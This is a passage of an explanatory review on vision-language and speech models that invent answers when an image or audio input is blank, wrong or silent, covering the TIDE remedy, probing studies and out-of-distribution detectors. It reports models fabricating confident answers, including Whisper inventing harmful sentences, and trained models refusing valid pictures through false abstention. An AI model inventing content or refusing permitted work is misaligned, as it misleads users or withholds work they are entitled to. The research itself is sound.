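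Suppose a model recognises skin conditions perfectly, and that among the photos it associates with the question "What is this mole?", 50% show melanoma, 30% a harmless mole and 20% something else. Without a photo, the model will answer "melanoma" half the time. Melanoma might account for only one in a hundred moles seen in a clinic, but it is more common in the photos because people photograph and publish unusual moles more often than ordinary ones. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported so much disease when it was given no image.

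Ahmed and colleagues simplify further by replacing the average with the single most likely image, so the model in the example would answer "melanoma" every time. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the same request, however, Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses, which fits the average better than the simplification. Neither study shows that the model forms anything like an image internally. Ben-Levi and colleagues, who trained probes to predict mirages, consider both a spurious internal image and bias from the text possible mechanisms.

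Some of the best evidence for this account comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B more ordinary training using only correctly matched questions and images. Its accuracy on such pairs rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the share of blank and wrong images it accepted as evidence rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Further practice at answering removed almost all of the model's original tendency to decline.

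### Training with the wrong picture

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called TIDE. The first stage trains the model to tell the correct picture for each question from four incorrect ones, by rewarding a closer match between the question and the correct picture. This stage adjusts only the projection that carries the encoder's output into the language model.

The second stage teaches the model what to reply when the picture is no use. Each training question appears four times: with its correct picture, with a black picture, with a wrong picture of the same kind (for a chest X-ray, another patient's X-ray), and with a picture from a different field (such as a photo of a receipt). The target reply is the correct answer for the first version and, for the other three, a short statement that the picture is blank or does not show what the question is about. This stage used 12,000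 examples, made from 3,000 questions, and adjusted a small set of added weights in the language model.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten open models. For three of them, they repeated the training with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, giving 15 trained versions in total. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions, again with four pictures each. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using a written caption of the picture that the model had received. The models accepted between 45.0% and 88.2% of the blank and wrong pictures as evidence before training, and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards.

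The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds.

| Picture shown with the question | Error | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Picture from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong picture of the right kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct picture | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong pictures of the right kind, and the same was true of all 15 trained versions. A black square is easy to recognise without reading the question, but a model has to compare the details of a chest X-ray with the question to notice that it belongs to another patient or doesn't show the feature the question mentions. Some of these cases are hard for people too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 wrong pictures, compared with 13 of 140 black ones.

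The judge flagged nearly all the replies that the human annotators considered mirages, but the annotators agreed with only about 60% of its flags. The true rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, both before and after training.

The second proposition concerns a model that receives no image, but TIDE trains and tests models with a black image, which still supplies visual tokens. The results therefore don't establish whether a model trained with TIDE would also decline when those tokens are missing.

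### Which part of the training does the work

Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem in support of the first stage, but it concerns a different training objective from the one they used. In the theorem, the model sees a question, its correct answer and several candidate pictures. Each picture's score is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of that answer, compared with having no picture:

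score of picture v = log p(answer | question, v) − log p(answer | question, no image)

Training then penalises the model unless the correct picture has the highest score. A model that ignores pictures gives all of them the same score. With five candidates, it assigns each a probability of one-fifth, and its penalty is log 5, or about 1.6. A model that uses the pictures can get a lower penalty. When any positive multiple of this penalty is added to the ordinary one, a model that ignores its images can no longer be optimal, provided the images contain some information about the answers.

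The first stage of TIDE compares the question with the pictures directly, without using the answer, and runs before the second stage instead of being added to the ordinary penalty. Because this differs from the theorem's objective, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first stage will make a model use its images. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the theorem's objective as a diagnostic, the mirage rate stayed close to the original model's.

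This is partly because the formula's last term, the only one that involves a missing image, is the same for every candidate picture. It lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which picture scores highest. Training can therefore make the model look at its pictures, but it never changes how the model responds when the image is missing.

In practice, the first stage alone made mirages more common, raising the rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. Reversing the stages was no better for this model, with rates of 50.9% to 57.6%, although the reverse order gave the lower rate for five of the 15 trained versions.

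Most of the benefit comes from the second stage. Ahmed and colleagues used that stage alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, varied the examples, and compared the results on a separate set of 500 questions. The next table shows the results.

| Training examples | Mirages: black | Mirages: same kind | Mirages: other field | Declined on correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
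| Correct pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on black pictures teaches the model to decline only black pictures. In the last row, the model learned to give the same refusal when the correct picture could not answer the question, but it still accepted most blank and wrong pictures. This matches OpenAI's results, where a model improved greatly on missing charts but only modestly on other questions it should have declined.

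The training worked on subjects it had not covered. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten fields out of training, the mirage rate in that field averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% they got by training on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the full method cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged. The second stage alone cut it to 7.3%, so the first stage may add a little. None of the trained versions improved on the original on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's answers depend on what a picture shows, so although TIDE teaches a model when to decline, it does not appear to make it see better.

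### The price of declining

False abstention means declining to answer although the needed input is present. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it averaged 14.8% after TIDE but ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four random seeds. The seeds with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. In one version of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the false abstention rate was 44.3% and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

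Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often pictures are missing. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 questions arrive with a black picture and the other 980 with the correct one. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE would prevent about 15 mirages and cause about 120 additional refusals. That would be a poor trade-off for a shopping assistant, but a hospital might accept it if a refusal only means that a nurse has to look at the picture.

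Developers can adjust the balance after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the sentence for declining slightly less probable in one trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. False abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, and the mirage rate was 10.3%. At the same level of false abstention, two seeds that had looked very different had mirage rates within 2.7 percentage points of each other. The variation between seeds therefore reflects how readily each version declines more than how well it tells good pictures from bad.

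A model can be right to decline a real picture, because a blurred picture may no longer contain the answer. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct pictures, a version trained with the second stage alone declined up to 74.8% of them, compared with 22.2% when they were sharp.

Simpler methods make the model decline more valid pictures. When the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B was instructed to abstain if it lacked evidence, its mirage rate fell to 7.0%, but it declined 38.0% of valid pictures. Asking it to decide first whether the picture supported the question cut mirages to 0.8% but raised false abstention to 71.4%. Larger models in the same family do somewhat better. Before any extra training, the mirage rate was 45.0% with 7 billion parameters and 28.1% with 72 billion, and TIDE lowered the larger model's rate to 10.1%.

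### Speech recognisers and silence

Speech-to-text programs have a similar problem. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes transcribes silence or background noise as fluent sentences, such as "Thank you for watching." Phrases like this are common at the end of online videos, so they are a likely guess for audio with no words in it.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of recorded speech contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% included harmful content, such as violence or false claims about a person. Whisper invented text more often when transcribing people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses.

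Whisper's failures are harder to explain by missing training examples, because OpenAI trained it on some audio without speech, with a special marker as the correct output. The probability of that marker was still an unreliable sign of silence on its own, so some exposure to empty inputs is evidently not always enough. OpenAI got better results by combining that probability with a measure of the model's confidence in the words it produced.

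More targeted training can help. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang and colleagues studied the 20 attention heads in the part of Whisper that writes the text, switching them off one at a time. Attention heads are components that control which earlier information a layer draws on. Three of the heads accounted for more than 75% of the text that Whisper invented from recordings of city noise. They retrained only those three on audio without speech, which removed more than 80% of the inventions and raised the error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points, a much smaller loss than TIDE's. Silence is also an easier case than another patient's X-ray, since a recogniser can detect it without comparing the recording with a question.

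## Gaps that register inside the model but not in its answer

A little training can teach a model to decline when its picture is black, so its activations must already contain some signal that the training can use. Researchers have looked for such signals in models without special training. The evidence is good that models register black frames and still describe a picture, but it is weaker for letters and for details of real pictures.

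### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish red traffic lights from green ones. They run the model on 1,000 photos, half of each colour, and save the row of numbers, h, that one layer computes at one position. Then they look for a weight for each number, collected in a row w, and a constant b, such that

probability of red = σ(w · h + b)

is high for red lights and low for green ones. Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fit the weights on some of the photos and test them on the rest. The model itself does not change.

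The model's later layers may not use this weighted sum, so even a score of 99% on new photos doesn't show that the colour affects the answer. The probe may also be detecting the bright lamp's position rather than its colour, because the red lamp is usually at the top of the signal in the photos it was trained on. Testing on new photos won't reveal this if their lamps are arranged the same way.

### Nine models and a black frame

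Hong and Quan drew their 1,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Of these, 350 are about whether an object is present, 250 are about where something is, 150 are about how many objects there are, and 250 require outside knowledge. Besides the photo and the black frame, each model received a frame of random noise and an unrelated photo. Another language model judged whether each reply invented content, and it was about 95% accurate in a manual check of 200 cases.

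The probes separated black frames from photos almost perfectly from the first layer in every model except Llama-3.2-11B, where the probe failed at first but was perfect by the fourth layer. That model takes in picture information through added attention layers instead of as a sequence of visual tokens. Probes also separated noise frames from photos, so they weren't relying only on blackness. When Hong and Quan randomly labeled real photos, the same kind of probe averaged 48% to 49% accuracy in the three models they tested this way, about the same as guessing.

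The replies differed far more than the probe results did.

| Model | Correct with photo | Invented answer: black frame | Invented answer: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 45.8% | 57.8% |
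| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0% | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 52.3% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |

A model's accuracy on real photos is a poor predictor of how often it will invent answers when there is nothing to see. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about real photos almost equally well, but Molmo2-4B invented answers for more than twice as many black frames.

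To find out where the signal stops mattering, Hong and Quan computed three scores for each question. Write S(a | image) for the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a statement a, given the question and an image. The first score, latent anomaly detection, uses a short list of statements such as "The image is completely black":

anomaly score = maxₐ [ S(a | black) − S(a | photo) ]

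If a statement's average log-probability per token is −4 with the photo and −1 with the black frame, the score is 3, so its tokens are on average about 20 times (e³) as probable with the black frame.

The visual necessity score measures how far the model's predictions for the next token, t, move when the photo disappears:

necessity score = Σₜ P(t | photo) · log [ P(t | photo) / P(t | black) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Hong and Quan averaged it over the 30% of positions in the reply where it was largest, because much of the wording in any reply doesn't depend on the picture.

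The competition score compares the reply that the model gave to the black frame with a*, the statement that gained most in the anomaly score:

competition score = S(reply | black) − S(a* | black)

The anomaly and necessity scores, together with the reply itself, sort the 9,000 pairs of model and question into four categories.

| Category | Anomaly score | Necessity score | Reply to black frame | Share |
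|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 1.5 or less | – | any | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | any | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | ordinary answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | refuses or reports the blank | 47.8% |

Some of the names are too strong. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases labeled "perceptual blindness", yet a probe could distinguish black frames from photos in that model from the first layer on. The model registered the black frame, but this did little to make statements about blackness more probable. "Visual sycophancy" suggests an attempt to please, although nobody pressured the models. Hong and Quan offer "visual akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, as an equally good name.

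The 28.1% also depends on the thresholds. Raising the necessity threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share from 35.8% to 14.7%. The total share of invented answers does not depend on the thresholds, and averages 47% of black frames across the nine models. It is larger than 28.1% because most replies in the "language shortcut" category and nearly all of those under "perceptual blindness" were invented too. A few of these answers may be reasonable, since some questions can be answered by guessing without the picture.

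Reading the replies would usually not have revealed the signal. Two people coded 150 of the pairs without knowing the scores. Of the 25 replies they agreed were "visual sycophancy", 20 answered directly, with no hint that anything was wrong with the image.

### A correction that changed the main result

Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy at 75.9% and refusal at 0.0%. They used the competition score to distinguish the two, on the assumption that a model's reply to a black frame was always invented. A reply counted as sycophancy if it was more probable than the most probable statement that the frame was black.

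But the model builds its reply from the most probable option at each step, so the reply will nearly always be more probable than a fixed sentence that somebody else wrote. It was in 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that passed the first two thresholds. In 4,299 of those, the reply was a refusal, often describing the image as completely black. The paper's own figures showed the error, since Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers for 1.1% of black frames but the old rule classified 98.9% of its pairs as sycophancy.

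Hong and Quan reclassified the existing replies without running any new experiments. They withdrew the claims that visual sycophancy is the dominant failure and that models have stopped refusing. The rank correlation between accuracy and sycophancy across the nine models changed from +0.60 to −0.65, so higher accuracy is now associated with less sycophancy. They also now conclude from the probes only that the blank registers inside the model, not that the model has kept the evidence it would need to answer and then ignored it.

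### Larger models, newer models and a failed remedy

The paper's summary that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often is true of Llama-3.2-Vision but not of Qwen2.5-VL. In Llama-3.2-Vision, invented answers rose from 45.8% with 11 billion parameters to 76.4% with 90 billion. In Qwen2.5-VL, they fell slightly, from 45.8% with 7 billion to 40.4% with 72 billion. Qwen2.5-VL's sycophancy share still rose, from 25.5% to 40.1%, because the larger model's predictions depended more on the picture and far fewer of its pairs counted as language shortcuts. Hong and Quan compressed both of the larger models to fit them into memory, which may have affected the comparison.

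Moving to the newer generation had a much clearer effect. Qwen3-VL-8B, close in size to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, invented answers for only 4.7% of black frames. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training caused the improvement, but the two generations also differ in other ways.

They also tried to repair Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In each of the 3,087 pairs, the preferred reply was the model's earlier answer with the photo, and the rejected reply was its earlier answer with the black frame. After training, the model invented answers for 99.7% of black frames, up from 45.8%, and its anomaly score rose from 3.85 to 9.04.

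Hong and Quan explain this as the model memorising the preferred wording without learning to rely on the picture. Their correction suggests a simpler cause. They had chosen the training pairs with the old rule, and nearly two-thirds of the test questions that it labelled sycophancy for this model were actually refusals. If the training questions were similar, the training mostly discouraged honest statements that the image was black. Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model to give such statements and got the opposite result.

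A second attempt rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning over the original invented answers. Overall accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points, mainly because the model became too cautious when asked whether an object was present.

An outside program can still make some use of the scores. When Hong and Quan kept only the best-scoring half of the answers, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on average, though not for Pixtral-12B, which has the largest share of visual sycophancy.

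### Signals when the picture is present

A real picture can also lack the thing a question asks about. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies neurons in several models that respond to words for things not in the picture. In yes-or-no questions about such things, these neurons were highly active whether or not the model correctly answered "no".

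Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for answers that a model gives when shown a picture but without relying on it. This can't be seen in the reply alone, so they inferred it from a second run without the picture. They labelled the first reply a mirage if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and sound if the model without the picture said that it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty because it had no image. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

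A probe trained on such labels might learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage and another did not, and these two examples formed a pair with the same picture and nearly the same question. The next table shows how well several methods classified new examples after training on these pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The simple probe uses activations taken between layers during the run with the picture. The difference probe uses those activations minus the ones from the run without the picture.

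| Model and benchmark | Simple probe | Difference probe | Words of the reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B: VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B: MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B: MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B: VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B: MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B: MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

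The simple probe beat the classifier given only the text, though only slightly on some benchmarks. The difference probe's figures are less impressive than they look, because the probe uses data from the run without the picture, and the model's reply in that run also determines the label. Some of the probe's success may come from this overlap.

Another weakness is that the labels can be wrong. Suppose a model examines an X-ray properly and finds fluid around the lungs, but would also have guessed "fluid" without the X-ray. The scheme labels this sound answer a mirage because the two replies match. The probes may therefore be detecting answers that were easy to guess more than answers that ignored the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a stand-in and that they have not tested cause and effect.

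From the differences between benchmarks, they propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the picture. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. The radiology questions gave the clearest probe results, and GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the picture for 98% of the radiology questions that produced mirages, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question alone helps the model:

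prior harnessing index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on the radiology questions. The wording of the radiology questions therefore made the correct answer less probable on average, so it seems unlikely that the model was getting the answer from the text.

The model could have been guessing badly from the text, so this doesn't show that it was using a false image. If the two were distinct, separating the questions that need a picture from those that don't should also have made the probes more accurate, and it did not. If further work confirmed the distinction, it would matter in practice, because cleaning a benchmark's text would help only with answers that come from the text.

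### Letters that a model encodes and then miscounts

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar mismatch in letter counting. They gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct count was one, two or three equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet at the last token of the word, a probe recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model.

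The count was harder to decode later in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token, where the model chooses its answer, so some of the information apparently doesn't reach that point.

Datta and colleagues tracked the answer from layer to layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from earlier layers to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the wrong answer began to score higher than the correct one. The researchers conclude that late components suppress a correct count that the model has already computed.

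The measurement does not establish that conclusion, because it covered only prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the wrong answer must be ahead by the final layer. If the earlier layers favour neither answer, that lead must appear in a later layer, and it will look like suppression of the correct answer even if the correct answer was never ahead.

They also used activation patching, which does test cause and effect. One run uses a clean prompt, such as the number of a's in "apple", and another uses an altered prompt, such as the number of a's in "ada". The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the altered run, lets the model finish, and checks how far its preference returns to the clean answer:

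share restored = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Each term is the model's score for the clean prompt's correct count minus the average score of the two leading alternatives. If this difference is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 0.5 after patching, the copied activation has restored half of the lost preference for the correct count.

No single attention head was found to carry the letter information to the answer. The effects of patching individual heads were mostly small and scattered over many layers. One head in a late layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is consistent with suppression. However, the patching used only prompts on which the model already leaned towards the correct count, so it doesn't directly explain the errors.

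The probe results are also open to question, because Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. They argued that a probe cannot have memorised words that were not in its training data. This rules out memorising, but the probe could still rely on a shortcut such as word length. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one, so a probe that detects length will often get the count right.

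*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such shortcuts can matter. In the paper's first counting task, a word's length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common answer. Probes beat simple predictors of this kind in only 2 of 16 models. In a redesigned task where length, repeated letters and the choice of letter revealed almost nothing about the count, probes beat the simple predictors in 14 of the 16. Models therefore encode something about letter counts, but a figure of 80% obtained without such checks probably overstates how much.

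Acharya and colleagues also separate what a model stores with a word from what it computes when asked. They applied probes to the word "cat" in a sentence that asks nothing about it, and to the end of a prompt that asks for its last letter. In every model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings, and it did not grow reliably with model size.

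The question produced an additional signal in the second half of the network, and this one did grow with model size. The last letter was harder to read from the answer position than from the word's own tokens in the smallest model, but easier in the largest, Phi-4. A probe that finds a letter at the answer position may therefore be detecting information the model produced in response to the question, rather than knowledge it already had and withheld.

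Models leave more information unused on some tasks than on others. When the task was to identify a word's last letter, probes beat the models' own answers by 42 percentage points in the smallest models and by 1 point in the largest. On the redesigned counting tasks, the difference was about 10 to 15 points at every size. That difference is only a rough measure of unused knowledge, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled words, while the model had three examples in its prompt.

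### Asking the model what it is missing

Users can't probe a commercial model's internals, but they can ask it whether it has the input it needs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) compared answers to that question with what the models then did. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

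In one task, a model was given a film's plot summary without its poster and asked to name the film's genres. It also had to say which genres it would name if it had the poster too, and whether the summary alone was enough to decide. The researchers then supplied both and compared the new answer with the old one. They repeated the test with the poster first, and used the same method on three other tasks. Two used mathematical problems about functions and networks, where the text and the picture carry the same information. The third had 55 questions about driving scenes, with the six camera views split into two sets of three.

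In 78 of the 80 settings (ten models, four tasks and two starting inputs), the answer changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, it never changed. The table gives medians.

| Task | Predicted a change | Answer changed | Called the input insufficient | Called it insufficient, when the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Network problems | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
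| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 58.6% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A perfectly calibrated model could produce much of the gap between the first two columns, even though the gap looks like overconfidence. Suppose that, given only the summary, a model's final answer has a 40% chance of being "drama" and a 20% chance of being each of three other answers. Its best single prediction is "drama", the answer it has already given. It would therefore predict no change every time, but its answer would change in 60% of cases.

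The judgement of whether the input is sufficient avoids this problem, but its reliability varied by task. In the driving task, a claim of insufficiency was a good sign that the answer would change, with a median precision of 100%, compared with 28.7% for random flags. For films, the precision was 77.6%, compared with about 70% for random flags. The models could therefore detect to some extent when they needed more camera views, but could barely detect when they needed the poster. In the mathematical tasks, a model could reasonably call one version sufficient because the other added no information. The answers changed because the models read one version better than the other.

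Part of the result comes from the wording of the prompt, which told the models they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that remark for two of the models, predicted changes for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. The actual rate fell only to 62.9% when genre lists that overlapped by at least three-quarters were counted as the same.

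Models also misjudged inputs they had already received. Given both the summary and the poster, they reported that for 14.3% of films, neither alone would have been enough. When they were tested with each input alone, neither was enough for 38.0% of films. The study compared only the models' replies, so it does not show whether a better signal exists inside them.

### Do the signals affect the answers?

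To show that a model does not use a signal, researchers have to change the signal and find that the answer stays the same. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) tried this with three open models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. The logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer for 68.5% to 91.0% of the models' errors. Patching activations at those layers almost never corrected the answer, succeeding in at most 1 of 50 cases at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer in their middle layers but that this encoding does not determine the reply.

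Neither half of that conclusion is secure. With only two possible answers and a dozen or more layers to search, the correct answer will often rank first in at least one of them. When LLaVA answered wrongly, its middle layers nearly always favoured "yes" if "yes" was correct, but hardly ever favoured "no" if "no" was correct. This could mean they lean towards "yes" whatever the photo shows.

The patching test has a more basic problem. Suppose a photo contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang copied in activations from a correctly answered question with the opposite correct answer, so in this case from one the model had rightly answered "no". The patch counted as a success if the reply changed to "yes". But activations from a "no" run should push the reply towards "no", if they have any effect. The test would probably have failed even if the middle layers completely controlled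 the answer.

One attention head in InternVL3-8B was an exception. Patching it changed 13 of 50 answers in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. In the second sample, replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size changed 7 answers, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the head. The head attended almost entirely to its own position and did not itself encode "yes" or "no".

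Veikherman and colleagues' probe had found the correct colour, material or shape in most of the errors made by two models. They then increased the models' attention to the part of the picture that contained the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference suggests that the models had failed to use some evidence that they could have used. Still, three-quarters of the errors with readable evidence remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object first.

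They also calculated how wrong their estimates could be. If the probe finds nothing in a share n of errors, and has a chance m of finding nothing when the evidence is absent, then the evidence is absent in at most n/m of errors. Nobody can measure m directly, so they added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then found nothing, assuming that m is at least that high. For LLaVA, n was 15.6% and the rate with noise was about 69%, so the evidence was absent in at most 22.5% of errors and present but unused in at least 77.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was present but unused in at least 61.0%. The assumption could fail if the activations for a recognised banana favour "yellow" whatever its colour, because noise hides the banana along with its colour.

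The evidence that models have a signal they don't use is strongest for black frames. Probes detect these frames almost perfectly, even in models that nearly always invent an answer. Ahmed and colleagues eliminated mirages on black pictures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training only weights added to its language model, so the encoder must already have been supplying the necessary information. The evidence for colours and materials is reasonable but comes from two models of about seven billion parameters. The evidence for letter counts is less certain, because much of what probes detect may be word length.

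A direct test of the signal that the probes read is still missing, even for black frames. Researchers could take the direction in which activations for black frames and photos differ, add it while a model processes a real photo, and see whether the model reports a blank image. They could also remove it while Qwen3-VL-32B processes a black frame, and see whether the model stops refusing and starts inventing content. Changes of the same size in random directions would show whether any effect came from the signal or from disturbing the model. If adding the direction produced refusals in Qwen3-VL-32B but not in Molmo2-4B, that would be good evidence that Molmo2-4B registers the blank but has never learned to act on it.

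## Detectors for unfamiliar inputs and where they fail

When a model describes a picture that it registered as blank, a separate program could still flag the problem. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are the best-studied programs of this kind. They respond to anything unfamiliar, so engineers can use them without listing everything that might go wrong. They work well on some kinds of unfamiliar input and badly on others. But many perceptual gaps involve familiar inputs, which even a perfect detector would not flag.

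### Three ways to score an input

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to sort microscope slides of colon tissue into types, and someone uploads a chest X-ray by mistake. The classifier has no option for "none of these", so it will name a tissue type. A detector should flag the X-ray before anyone acts on the answer.

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence. For an input x, the classifier computes a score sₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them:

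MSP(x) = maxₖ [ exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

With three classes and logits of 5, 1 and 0, the MSP is 97.6%. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 50.6%, so a detector with a threshold of 80% would flag the input. The MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, −2 and −3 also give 97.6%. A variant called the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), also reflects the overall level of the logits, and falls from 5.02 for the first set to 2.02 for the third.

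A second family measures distance in feature space. The classifier's last layer before the logits turns each input into a row of numbers, its features z. Engineers compute the average features μₖ of each class in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then

distance(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

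Dividing by the covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training data vary little. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance in the first feature and 16 in the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from the input to, say, the fiftieth-closest training example rather than to an average.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use density instead of distance. After training the classifier, they fit one bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and add them up:

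density(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the share of training examples in class k. A low density signals an unfamiliar input. They keep the softmax probabilities for a different purpose, to recognise ambiguity. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should produce an uncertain classification, but it is not unfamiliar. On unfamiliar inputs, they found, softmax uncertainty can be high, low or anything in between, and it can differ between networks trained on the same data.

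The third family needs no classifier. Engineers train a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) over whole inputs, and flag any input with a low density. Researchers usually report this likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the input, so a lower figure means a more likely input.

### Grading a detector

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one.

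Suppose a detector gives three familiar pictures scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones scores of 3, 5 and 6. There are nine ways to pair a familiar picture with an unfamiliar one, and only the pair scoring 4 and 3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank familiar inputs as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

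Another common measure, FPR@95, is the rate of one kind of error when the threshold is set to keep the other kind at 5%. Lower is better, and a detector that does no better than chance scores 95%.

Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose. Engineers tune some detectors' settings on samples of unfamiliar data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that such a detector may learn to recognise just the collection of pictures it was tuned on, and still pass a test on held-out pictures from that collection. A fairer test uses pictures from a collection the engineers did not tune on.

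### Where detectors work

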